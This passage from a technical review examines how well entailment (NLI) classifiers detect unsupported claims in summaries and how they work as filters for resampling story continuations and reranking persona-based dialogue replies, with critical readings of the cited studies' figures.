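Summary length is another possible explanation. CNN summaries run to several sentences, and one wrong detail can get lost among true ones. GauntletScore beat Reader A on 15 of these summaries, and in eight of them the gain came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. The errors it caught were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer the article never names. The CNN set has only 57 unsupported summaries, so all these rates are rough.

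### Rewording

"There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face". It equally entails "The sweat had built up on his face", and a classifier that understood either hypothesis would give both the same label. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested whether classifiers do this:

1. They kept only the pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly.
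2. A language model rephrased each hypothesis until it had five versions that the same classifier judged to entail the original, and the original to entail them.
3. They put each version in place of the original hypothesis and ran the classifier again.

Two people checked 100 of the rephrasings and found 99% of them equivalent to the original. On MultiNLI, which the classifiers were trained on, at least one of the five versions changed the label for 12.9% of hypotheses on average. On other datasets the average was 23.7%, and the worst case was 57.5%. The classifier had also labeled the two wordings as equivalent, so each change means its predictions are inconsistent. A smaller model distilled from one of the classifiers changed labels more often than the original classifier, 16.8% against 12.4% on MultiNLI.

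The chance that any single rewording flips the label is lower than these figures, because each hypothesis was reworded five times. But selection normally involves several wordings too. Drafts from one language model often state the same facts in slightly different words, so a reranker partly sorts them by which wording happens to suit the classifier. Resampling likewise gives an unsupported claim extra chances to be worded in a way that passes.

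### Long sources and scattered evidence

Zhang and colleagues give the average premise in common NLI datasets as 16 to 80 tokens. The source documents in their two benchmarks of summaries average 439 and 2,566. Mishra and colleagues had shown how badly a sentence-trained classifier could do with a whole article as the premise. Later models cope far better but still lose ground: Reader A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% on documents under 200 words to 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. (The mix of datasets differs between the two groups, so length may not account for the whole drop.)

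SummaC avoids long premises by comparing sentence with sentence, but a single outlier can distort the score from its basic formula. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that sorts all the probabilities for a summary sentence into a histogram and learns from labelled examples how to convert the histogram into a score.

Neither version can combine two pieces of evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimated from word overlap that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, merge content from more than one document sentence. In at least half of those cases, the document sentences were too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window. For summaries of government reports, they were at least 15 sentences apart in 64% of cases.

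Zhang and colleagues give the example of a machine-written summary saying that Lufthansa "has launched a fresh legal challenge" against a pilots' strike that could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article it summarizes supports the legal challenge but never mentions 1,000 flights. With the whole summary sentence as the hypothesis, no sentence of the article scored above 0.61 on their rescaled measure, even though the article supports half of the summary sentence. After they split the sentence in two, the supported claim about the legal challenge scored 7.81 and the unsupported claim about the cancellations scored 1.74.

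Their method, InFusE, combines this splitting with a premise that grows as needed. For each shortened summary sentence it works as follows:

1. Score every document sentence against the summary sentence in both directions, and rank the document sentences by the sum. The reverse direction matters because a document sentence that backs only part of the summary sentence cannot entail the whole of it, but the summary sentence may entail the document sentence.
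2. Start with the top-ranked document sentence as the premise and add the others one at a time.
3. Stop when the probability of *neutral* stops falling, since further sentences are then no longer helping to settle the question.
4. Take the entailment probability from just before that point.

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. Zhang and colleagues report that InFusE did best on both of their benchmarks and that the splitting helped on every type of summary they tried.

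MiniCheck addresses the same weakness through its training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences taken together, and removing one of the two created an unsupported example. A model can't learn to tell the two versions apart by finding the single sentence most similar to the fact. The approach is related to Falsesum, by Utama and colleagues, but it changes the source instead of inserting plausible errors into the summary.

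Splitting a text into parts and requiring every part to pass creates more chances for a false alarm. GauntletScore, which checks claims part by part, accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia, while Reader A accepted 88% by reading each claim whole. In a sample of its errors, GauntletScore had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to accept claims because of a trivial missing detail. A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source rejected 107 supported claims across the benchmark and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

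Entailment checks can also be less reliable on whole responses than on single claims. The decision model Clef scores 87.3% on single claims from RAGTruth on the leaderboard, but only 68.2% on whole RAGTruth responses in Liu and colleagues' test. Decider's score fell less, from 89.0% to 82.7%. The prompts and samples also differed, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much judging whole responses lowers scores.

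### Text unlike the training data

High accuracy on an NLI test set is weak evidence of high accuracy on other data. The largest classifier that Arakelyan and colleagues tested labelled 91.4% of MultiNLI pairs correctly. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool such classifiers, its accuracy was 53.0%, 35.4% and 38.8%. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time.

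Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, compared classifiers of this kind with general language models. They trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on all of SNLI and the language models on only 10,000 of its pairs. They then tested all the models on other datasets, divided into a harder group, with datasets such as Adversarial NLI, and an easier group, with datasets such as MultiNLI.

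| Model | Training on SNLI | SNLI accuracy | Harder datasets | Easier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | all pairs | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | all pairs | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 pairs | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 pairs | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

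After training on SNLI, the models score nearly the same on it. On the harder datasets, Gemini beats the trained DeBERTa by 17 points with that training and by 28 points without it. Training on SNLI raised Gemini's score on SNLI by 10 points but lowered it on the harder datasets by 11. A developer who trains and tests a checker on the same dataset would see the gain but miss the loss on other datasets.

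Stacey and colleagues counted a dataset as harder if their trained GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, so the grouping depends partly on that model's own results. Most of the pairs were written by people, so the results are indirect evidence about generated text. In one attempt to improve performance, they replaced a small part of the training set with examples written by a language model. Simple examples helped on the easier datasets, while longer, more complex ones helped on both easier and harder datasets.

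### Entailment classifiers against language models

When the texts are short and the right answer is known, a good classifier can keep up with a large language model. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected 3,000 answers from language models to questions with known answers, and people marked whether each one matched the reference. The check used the model's answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. A DeBERTa classifier trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets agreed with people on 83.6% of the answers, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o did. Adding a flag for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer raised this to 84.5%. (The paper's abstract says 89.9%, but its results table gives the lower figures.)

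The other figures in the table imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would already agree with people about 73% of the time. The classifier does clearly better than that, but even with the flag it leads GPT-4o, now an old model, by less than a point.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) compares a multilingual classifier with a newer model. Its score measures whether an LLM's answer states the same fact as a reference answer. The score requires entailment in both directions and falls as the contradiction and neutral probabilities rise. Human annotators checked 50 answers in each of five languages.

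| Language | Entailment classifier | GPT-5 | ROUGE-L (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.3% | 94% | 62% |
| Turkish | 91.7% | – | – |
| English | 88.3% | 96% | 66% |
| German | 86.7% | 94% | 68% |
| Russian | 85.0% | – | – |

With 50 answers per language, each classifier figure could be off by seven to ten points, so the ranking of the languages is unreliable. GPT-5 does better than the classifier in all three languages where Xiang and colleagues tested it, though only slightly in Chinese. Both do far better than counting shared words.

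How well a checker picks the worse of two candidates depends on the task. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave each checker a source sentence with one sound rendering and one that adds or changes something. For example, if the source describes cold, wet weather, a rendering that says "cold and windy" is an error, but one that mentions only the cold is acceptable.

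An entailment classifier reached an F1 score of 0.90 at finding errors in English paraphrases. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored between 0.69 and 0.94, depending on the wording of the prompt. The classifier beat every language model on Swedish paraphrases. On translations between English and French or German, a language model beat the classifier in three of the four directions, perhaps because the classifier had to compare sentences in two languages.

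Based on these comparisons, a small classifier is a reasonable choice for short, single-language checks. It also needs little compute, and its results don't depend on prompt wording. None of the comparisons included long source documents or answers that draw on several passages, which is where the older classifiers fail most clearly.

### Errors that judges share

A single checker is right about four times in five, and taking a vote among several helps less when they make mistakes on the same claims, as these checkers do. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef gave them, compared with about 22 expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 66 may be mistakes in the human labels, which voting can't correct.

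Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label language-inference items that many people had already labelled. They calculated from the correlations between the models' errors that the panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges, depending on the dataset. The strong models were the most redundant. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong models with weaker ones that made different errors increased variety and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

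A majority vote of several judges can be less accurate than a single judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested language-model judges on FaithBench, a set of article summaries on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. The best single judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. A majority vote of three other models reached 80.7%, and adding o3 to the panel lowered that to 80.2%.

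More careful combinations do somewhat better. Liu and colleagues used the strongest decision model's verdict unless its confidence was low, in which case they used another decision model's. This beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five error types, although they chose the settings on the same items they scored. GauntletScore's combination beat two of its three members by about two points each. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it led the third, a general language model, by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

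### Ranking systems and judging single texts

A checker with these error rates can still tell which of two language models is more faithful. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's claims are unsupported, and that the checker rejects a share $a$ of the unsupported claims and a share $b$ of the supported ones. The share it rejects overall is:

$$ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both models, the difference between their rejection rates is the true difference multiplied by $a-b$, so the checker shrinks the difference but ranks the models in the same order. The factor $a-b$ is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

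On average, Reader A rejects unsupported claims at a rate of $a = 0.666$ and supported claims at a rate of $b = 0.109$. If 10% of one model's claims are unsupported and 20% of another's, Reader A would reject 16.5% of the first model's claims and 22.0% of the second's. A thousand claims from each model would normally be enough to rank the two correctly. But if Reader A were used as a filter, about 60% of the claims it discarded from the better model would be supported.

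*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for estimating error rates and comparing models. Correlation with human judgment can also make a checker look more reliable than it is. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) concludes that language-model evaluators often correlate best with human judgment. A high correlation can come from telling good systems from bad ones, and it doesn't give the chance that a verdict on a particular draft is right.

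Even the ranking of systems depends on the assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and the results on news summaries cast doubt on it. Reader A rejected 2.6% of the supported summaries in the CNN set, where summaries copy heavily from the source, and 23.5% in the XSum set, where they paraphrase it. A model that writes in its own words could therefore look less faithful than one that copies, even if both are wrong equally often. Among several drafts from a single model, a filter with the same tendency would favour those closest to the source's wording.

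## Resampling text continuations sentence by sentence

A checker that favours the wording of a summary's source document at least favours text that the source probably supports. A story or an opinion column has no source, so the only available premise is the text so far, and a new sentence that stays close to it is probably repeating it. Mersinias and Mahowald therefore tried resampling towards each of the three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and had people rate the results. This is the most direct test of whether such selection produces text that people prefer. People rated neutral text highest, but the size of the gain is uncertain because of the study's design.

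### Why a good continuation should be neutral

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with a speaker who begins "I have two cats." Continuing with "I don't have a cat" would contradict this, and "I have a cat" would repeat what the listener already knows. "One is orange" adds information, and it is the only neutral sentence of the three.

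They also express Grice's account as a formula, in which a speaker weighs what a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it:

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(i(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next sentence and $w$ is what the speaker believes. The term $i$ is the information the listener gains from $y$, and $c$ is the cost of $y$, which rises with length and complexity. If $x$ entails $y$, the listener gains nothing, so $i$ is zero. A sentence with the same $c$ but an $i$ of 10, which Merrill and colleagues consider modest, would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, so such a speaker would almost never write an entailed sentence.

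Real writers more often add a sentence that the preceding text already entails. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and counted how often the first five entailed the sixth. They counted only cases that two classifiers flagged and a manual check confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher. The share ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier point, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complains that a beer came with a lemon in it, then adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Few editors would cut that sentence, but a rule that keeps only neutral sentences would reject it. The loss is small because such sentences are rare.

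Language models seem to have the opposite bias to Grice's speaker. On four general NLI datasets, Merrill and colleagues found that models tended to give entailed sentences a higher probability than other sentences. A sampling method that sticks to the most probable wording should therefore produce more entailed sentences, and a filter against them should remove more of them.

The argument is weaker in the other direction, because a neutral sentence isn't necessarily a good one. "Paris is in France" is also neutral after "I have two cats." Grice asked speakers to be relevant as well as informative, and the neutral label doesn't measure relevance. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) reports that people interpret the neutral label inconsistently in existing NLI datasets.

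### Errors in GPT-3 text

Before building a filter, Mersinias and Mahowald checked whether the labels correlate with errors that readers notice. They used the Scarecrow dataset, which Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* Trained crowdworkers read a human-written, one-sentence prompt and a continuation of 80 to 145 tokens, then highlighted each problem in the continuation and assigned it one of ten types.

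Mersinias and Mahowald took the GPT-3 continuations generated with nucleus sampling at two settings, *p* = 0.40 (low randomness) and *p* = 0.96 (high randomness). They looked at four error types: redundant, self-contradictory, incoherent, and off-prompt (unrelated to the prompt or in conflict with it). They counted an error if at least half of the annotators had marked it. They then labelled the text with BART-large-mnli, a public classifier trained on MultiNLI, using the prompt as the premise.

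| GPT-3 text | Setting | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | low | 12.9% | 83.6% | 3.4% |
| All | high | 1.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% |
| Correct | low | 3.3% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Correct | high | 0.5% | 91.6% | 7.9% |
| Redundant | low | 28.9% | 68.9% | 2.2% |
| Redundant | high | 6.7% | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Off-prompt | low | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Off-prompt | high | 0% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
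| Self-contradictory | low | 0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Self-contradictory | high | 0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Incoherent | high | 4.5% | 63.6% | 31.8% |

Most of the text is neutral at both low and high randomness, as Grice's account predicts. The rest is mostly entailed when randomness is low and mostly contradictory when it is high. Redundant text is more often classified as entailment, and off-prompt and self-contradictory text is more often classified as contradiction.

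Some of these percentages are based on very few passages. The low-setting figures are consistent with 60 correct passages, 45 redundant ones, 8 off-prompt ones and 4 self-contradictory ones. If those counts are right, the 25% represents a single passage. At the low setting, only the comparison between correct and redundant text is based on much data.

On those counts, a filter that discarded every entailed passage at the low setting would remove 15 passages, 13 of them redundant, but miss the other 32 redundant passages. Discarding every contradictory passage at the high setting would work less well. It would remove about a quarter of the off-prompt text and a third of the incoherent text, but roughly 40% of what it discarded would be correct text.

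Comparing a paragraph only with its prompt is unlikely to detect some of these errors, because a paragraph can contradict or repeat itself and still be consistent with its first sentence. The resampling experiment therefore compares each new sentence with all the earlier ones.

### The resampling experiment

The generator was GPT-J, an open language model, and BART-large-mnli was again the classifier. For each prompt, Mersinias and Mahowald proceeded as follows:

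1. GPT-J drafts a continuation. Prompt and draft together can have up to 128 tokens.
2. The classifier takes the first sentence of the draft as the hypothesis and compares it with each earlier sentence in turn.
3. If the sentence satisfies the chosen rule against every earlier sentence, the program keeps it and moves to the next sentence of the draft. If it fails even once, the program discards it along with the rest of the draft.
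4. GPT-J drafts again from the text accepted so far.
5. The process stops when the continuation has at least three sentences and more than 256 characters, or after seven failed attempts in a row.

They restarted very short continuations from the prompt, and after two rounds every continuation had at least one accepted sentence.

The neutral rule required a neutral probability above 0.85, the entailment rule required entailment to be more likely than contradiction, and the contradiction rule required the reverse. The experiment produced 400 continuations, one for each combination of 50 Scarecrow prompts, two sampling settings, and four methods (the three rules and unfiltered GPT-J).

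Two undergraduates marked errors in the continuations and rated each from 1 to 5 for overall quality. After removing texts that lacked a second annotation or contained sensitive material, Mersinias and Mahowald had 326, or about 41 for each combination of rule and setting. The undergraduates' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.77, which is high for a judgment of this kind. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which had pairs of crowdworkers score similar continuations from one language model, reports a correlation of 0.235 for overall quality. The paper attributes this to continuations that were sometimes too alike to score differently.

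The table gives each rule's effect as the estimated difference in rating from unfiltered text (β in the regression).

| Rule | Low randomness (*p* = 0.40) | High randomness (*p* = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.54, significant at 5% | +0.70, significant at 1% |
| Entailment | lower, not significant | +0.49, significant at 1% |
| Contradiction | higher, not significant | about the same |

Mersinias and Mahowald's abstract calls the contradiction rule productive at low randomness, which is too strong because the difference was not significant. The ranking of neutral above entailment at high randomness is also weakly supported. The gap is 0.21 points, they report no test of it, and with about 40 texts on each side it could easily be chance.

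The error marks suggest where the gains came from. At high randomness, the neutral rule reduced off-prompt and incoherent errors, while the entailment rule reduced off-prompt errors but made the text more redundant. At low randomness, the neutral rule had no significant effect on any single error type, though redundancy fell the most, and the contradiction rule increased off-prompt errors. Four error types, three rules and two settings make 24 comparisons, so about one would reach the 5% level by chance. The drop in off-prompt errors under the neutral rule at high randomness is unlikely to be a chance result, since it was significant at 0.1%.

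### "Entailment" that is mostly neutral

The entailment and contradiction rules are weak tests of entailment and contradiction. The "save money" sentence about the library passed the entailment rule although its most likely label was neutral. If its small probabilities for entailment and contradiction were swapped, it would pass the contradiction rule instead, and it would pass the neutral rule either way. Since most sentences in ordinary prose are neutral towards most earlier ones, many decisions under the entailment and contradiction rules must have depended on tiny differences between two small probabilities.

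Mersinias and Mahowald chose the loose rules because a strict contradiction rule would rarely have accepted any sentence. This choice changes what the results mean, because the entailment rule is better understood as a filter that rejects any sentence leaning towards contradiction, and the contradiction rule as one that rejects any sentence leaning towards entailment.

That reading would explain the pattern. Removing contradictions helps at high randomness, which produces more of them. At low randomness, where repetition is more common, removing sentences that lean towards entailment might help, and the ratings under the contradiction rule weakly support this. The neutral rule rejects both kinds of sentence and does well at both settings.

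In their GPT-3 analysis, Mersinias and Mahowald found that, at high randomness, a higher entailment probability went with more off-prompt errors, yet the entailment rule produced text with fewer of them. This is easier to explain if the rule worked by keeping contradictions out than if entailment itself helped.

So the experiment is not evidence that readers like entailed continuations, even at high randomness. The poor result at low randomness is also not a fair test of a strict entailment rule, which would probably have done even worse because it would accept mainly restatements.

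### Unequal lengths and absolute ratings

Unfiltered continuations ran to a limit of 256 tokens, or nearly 200 words, including the prompt. Filtered ones could stop after 256 *characters*, or about 45 words, if they had three sentences. The unfiltered texts were therefore probably at least twice as long on average. They could also end mid-sentence at the limit, whereas the program built filtered texts from complete sentences.

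A longer text has more room for mistakes. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of contradictions in much longer machine-written stories grew roughly in proportion to length. If a rater lowers the score for each mistake, a filter that accepted sentences at random but stopped early might also beat the unfiltered text. Some of the 0.54 and 0.70 could therefore be due to the filtered text being shorter.

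Early stopping probably does not explain all of the gain, since it was not enough by itself to raise ratings. The entailment rule had the same stopping condition and still scored below unfiltered text at low randomness, and the contradiction rule gained nothing at high randomness. Comparing the rules with each other largely avoids the problem of early stopping. At low randomness, the neutral rule leads the entailment rule by more than 0.54 points, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the choice of label matters. To measure the gain over unfiltered text properly, the raters would have needed unfiltered continuations cut to the same number of sentences.

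The ratings also don't determine the win rate. Suppose a filter raises the average rating by half a point, and count a tie as half a win. The filter might prevent very bad output in a quarter of the texts, raising each by two points, and leave the rest unchanged, for a win rate of 62.5%. Or it might add one point to every second text, for a win rate of 75%. Averages of separate ratings cannot distinguish these cases. A rating of overall quality is still much closer to human preference than anything in the experiments on news summaries, and the two raters agreed so well that they were clearly responding to something in the text.

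### A weak generator

GPT-J was not trained on human preferences. Mersinias and Mahowald acknowledge that models with such training may make fewer of these errors and gain less from a filter. Later figures suggest that very little of the gain from removing contradictions would remain.

*Lost in Stories* introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, with an automatic judge (OpenAI's o4-mini) that must quote the conflicting passages. Li, Guo and colleagues found 0.113 contradictions and similar errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At Claude's rate, about one 200-word continuation in 100 would contain such an error, and at GPT-5's rate, about one in 440. A rule against contradiction would therefore catch very few errors at that length, but it would still flag some consistent text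 by mistake.

ConStory-Bench does not count redundancy, but a developer can reduce repetition without an entailment classifier. Dou and colleagues compared many sampling settings for GPT-3 and found that always choosing the most likely token gave the worst text, with more marked errors than text from the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Adding a frequency penalty to the same method, which lowers a token's score each time the token has already appeared, gave the best text, with about as few marked errors as text written by people. The penalty takes almost no compute, whereas the resampling loop may generate and check a sentence many times. Mersinias and Mahowald did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether their neutral rule would still help at low randomness once a penalty is applied.

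### An earlier test with paired comparisons

A year before their paper on nucleus sampling, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, had used a classifier's neutral probability in a different way. They worked with a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model that tended to repeat itself badly. Four extra models scored its candidate continuations for repetition, entailment, relevance and word choice, and the system chose candidates with a weighted sum:

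$$f(x, y) = \log P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, s_k(x, y)$$

$P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's own probability for continuation $y$ after context $x$, and each $\lambda_k$ is a learned weight for the score $s_k$. The entailment score compares the latest complete sentence with every earlier one and takes the lowest log probability of neutral:

$$s_{\text{entail}} = \min_{a}\, \log P(\text{neutral} \mid a, \text{latest sentence})$$

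The minimum serves the same purpose as the later experiment's requirement that a sentence pass against every earlier one. The earlier sentence is always the premise. Holtzman and colleagues explain that reversing the direction would be a mistake, since a new sentence that entails an earlier one may just be adding detail.

They then tested each component alone on hotel reviews. Crowdworkers saw two five-sentence continuations of the same review, one from the plain language model and one from the model with the extra score, and chose the better one or neither. They collected three judgments for each of 100 reviews.

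| Score added to the language model | Better | Neither | Worse | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50% | 23% | 27% | 61.5% |
| Entailment | 39% | 20% | 41% | 49% |
| Relevance | 36% | 22% | 42% | 47% |
| Word choice | 38% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| All four | 47% | 19% | 34% | 56.5% |

The entailment score made no visible difference to preference, though with only 100 reviews, the 49% is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. It also barely reduced the contradiction and repetition it was meant to reduce. On a scale from −2 to 2, workers rated the text 0.02 better for contradiction and 0.01 better for repetition. A simple score based on the similarity of nearby words helped far more, and worked better alone than all four scores together.

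This test was in some ways stricter, because the texts had equal numbers of sentences and the judgments were paired. But the classifier was poor. Holtzman and colleagues report an accuracy of 82% on SNLI and 68% on MultiNLI, and it used decomposable attention, the design that later did no better than random selection when Falke and colleagues used it to rerank summaries. Holtzman and colleagues' own explanations for the result are that hotel reviews differ from the classifier's training data and that the score could change only at the end of a sentence, so it gave no guidance while the model was writing one.

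The classifier also had more influence in one method than in the other. When its score is only one term in a sum, a fluent sentence with a bad entailment score can still be chosen, whereas the neutral rule of Mersinias and Mahowald excludes it. A better classifier that can reject sentences outright may well succeed where a weak one with a small weight in the sum failed, but nobody has compared the two methods using the same generator and text of equal length.

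In a 2018 comparison using passages from novels, workers preferred the full system's continuation to the novelist's own by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that the machine text often continued the scene in an obvious way, while the novelist's text was more surprising and referred back to earlier parts of the book. They also found it hard to get workers to spend much time on each text. Raters who read quickly may prefer filtered text because the filter makes it more predictable.

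### Longer stories

Contradictions should matter more in a long story, where a model can contradict a character's name or injury from thousands of words earlier. Developers have built consistency checks into story-writing systems, but mostly as one part among several. *Re3* (2022) describes a system for stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words that reranks alternative continuations and then edits passages that conflict with earlier facts. Human readers preferred the output of *STORYTELLER* (2025), a system that plans the plot, in 79% of comparisons with one story-writing model and in over 80% with the others. These large margins are for the whole system, and planning could account for all of them, so they don't show whether filtering helps.

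The recent system most similar to the 2023 experiment is ConWriter (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which writes a story scene by scene and accepts a scene only if it passes a check. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what it must not change. A draft fails if it contradicts what must already be true, leaves out a required change or makes a forbidden one. The language model then rewrites the offending sentences, and the system checks again until the scene passes or the attempts run out. This check is stricter than a neutral rule because the scene has to *entail* certain new facts as well as avoid contradicting old ones.

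Li, Yang and colleagues ran the system on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with three language models and used the benchmark's automatic judge to detect errors. For stories of at least 3,000 words, errors per 10,000 words fell from 1.07 to 0.13 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.17 to 0.04 with Qwen3.5-Plus. GPT-5.4-nano had no detected errors with or without the system.

The 79% reduction for Qwen greatly overstates the improvement. Going by the reported densities, the judge found one error in the 20 ordinary stories and one in the 20 ConWriter stories. The density fell because the ConWriter error occurred in a story of about 14,000 words, while the other occurred in one of about 3,000. DeepSeek did improve, from about ten errors to one. This fits the pattern that a check can help only if the generator makes mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is unknown whether readers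 would notice the improvement or mind the rewriting.

The automatic judge is also unreliable at such low error rates. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares human and automatic judgments of 36 stories for ConStory-Bench prompts, written using three methods of tracking earlier events. Human readers confirmed five types of error across all the stories. The automatic judge found four of the five and raised four false alarms, so half of its detections were wrong. If it had been used as a filter, it would have sent back about as many sound stories as faulty ones for rewriting.

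## Dialogue replies selected or edited for consistency

Unlike a story generator, a chat program usually has a premise besides the text so far, either a persona or a reference passage whose content it should pass on to the user. Welleck and colleagues used a persona and ranked replies lower if they contradicted it. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) used a Wikipedia passage and tried to produce replies that were entailed by it and still fit the conversation. The first approach made replies more consistent, while the second raised automatic scores but not human ones. Neither group asked people which replies they preferred.

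### Labels made from facts

Welleck and colleagues used Persona-Chat, in which paired crowdworkers chatted while each playing a persona described in four or five sentences. A classifier trained on SNLI's photo captions correctly labelled only 47% of the checked test pairs, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Welleck and colleagues therefore built their own training set, Dialogue NLI.

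Crowdworkers first reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (I, have_pet, dog). A program then attached the same triple to remarks in the conversations that named the same thing or closely resembled the persona sentence. The labels follow from the triples:

- Two sentences with the same triple are an *entailment* pair.
- A greeting, or any other remark without a triple, is *neutral* towards a persona sentence. So are facts of unrelated kinds, such as owning a car and owning pets.
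- Liking and disliking the same thing is a *contradiction*, and so is being both short and tall, or having both three sisters and four.

This gave 310,110 training pairs, but the derived labels are rough. Three workers checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the derived label for only 75%. An ESIM classifier trained on the new data was right on 92% of the pairs that passed this check.

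"Entailment" is also looser here than in the earlier experiments. One speaker mentions listening to music to focus for chess tournaments, and the dataset pairs this remark with "i like to play chess" as entailment. The remark implies the persona sentence, but the persona sentence does not imply that the speaker plays in tournaments. An entailing reply in this dataset therefore mentions a persona fact but may add details that the persona does not support.

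### Penalising contradictions

The chat program was a key-value memory network, which scores a list of ready-made replies and returns the best one. The classifier compared each candidate $i$ with every persona sentence. Its contradiction score $c_i$ is the classifier's highest confidence among the contradictions it found, or zero if it found none. The new ranking score is:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

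Here $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the original scores of the first and $k$-th candidates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$, so a top candidate that certainly contradicts the persona drops to the tenth candidate's original score. Neutral and entailing candidates keep their scores.

In one example, the persona loves country music, but the program's two top-ranked replies both deny liking it. The classifier flagged both as contradictions with at least 98% confidence, which moved them below replies such as "i really like country. do you have any pets?" That reply fits the persona but hardly answers the other speaker, who had just praised a Taylor Swift song.

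For automatic testing, Welleck and colleagues gave the program 31 candidates at a time: the reply a person had actually given, ten with the same triple, ten with a contradicting triple and ten random ones. Three test sets cover what speakers have, what they like and what they are like. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of candidate came first. (The entailing share appears to include the actual reply.)

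| Top candidate | Haves | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reply | 30.2% → 37.3% | 16.9% → 18.7% | 35.2% → 36.4% |
| Contradicting | 32.5% → 9.0% | 17.6% → 4.1% | 8.0% → 5.7% |
| Entailing | 55.2% → 74.6% | 77.9% → 90.6% | 87.5% → 88.6% |

On the first two sets, the penalty removed about three quarters of the contradictions but improved the program's selection of the actual reply much less. The test also favours the classifier, because the contradicting candidates come from the same kind of triples as the classifier's training labels.

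The penalty also works on stronger generators. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) tested three later dialogue models on these candidates. Each model ranked a contradicting reply first in 42% to 47% of cases, and adding a Dialogue NLI penalty cut this to 6% to 10%.

### Ratings from live conversations

Crowdworkers then held 100 conversations with each version of the program, with and without the penalty, each lasting at least five or six turns. After each conversation, the worker saw the program's persona, rated from 1 to 5 how well the program had represented it, and marked which replies were consistent with it and which contradicted it or an earlier remark. Welleck and colleagues calibrated the scores statistically because some workers rate more generously than others. The table gives means and standard deviations.

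| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, raw | 2.11 ± 1.12 | 2.34 ± 1.21 |
| Overall score, calibrated | 2.21 ± 0.26 | 2.38 ± 0.26 |
| Consistent replies, raw | 24% | 28% |
| Consistent replies, calibrated | 27% ± 7 | 35% ± 8 |
| Contradicting replies, raw | 23% | 19% |
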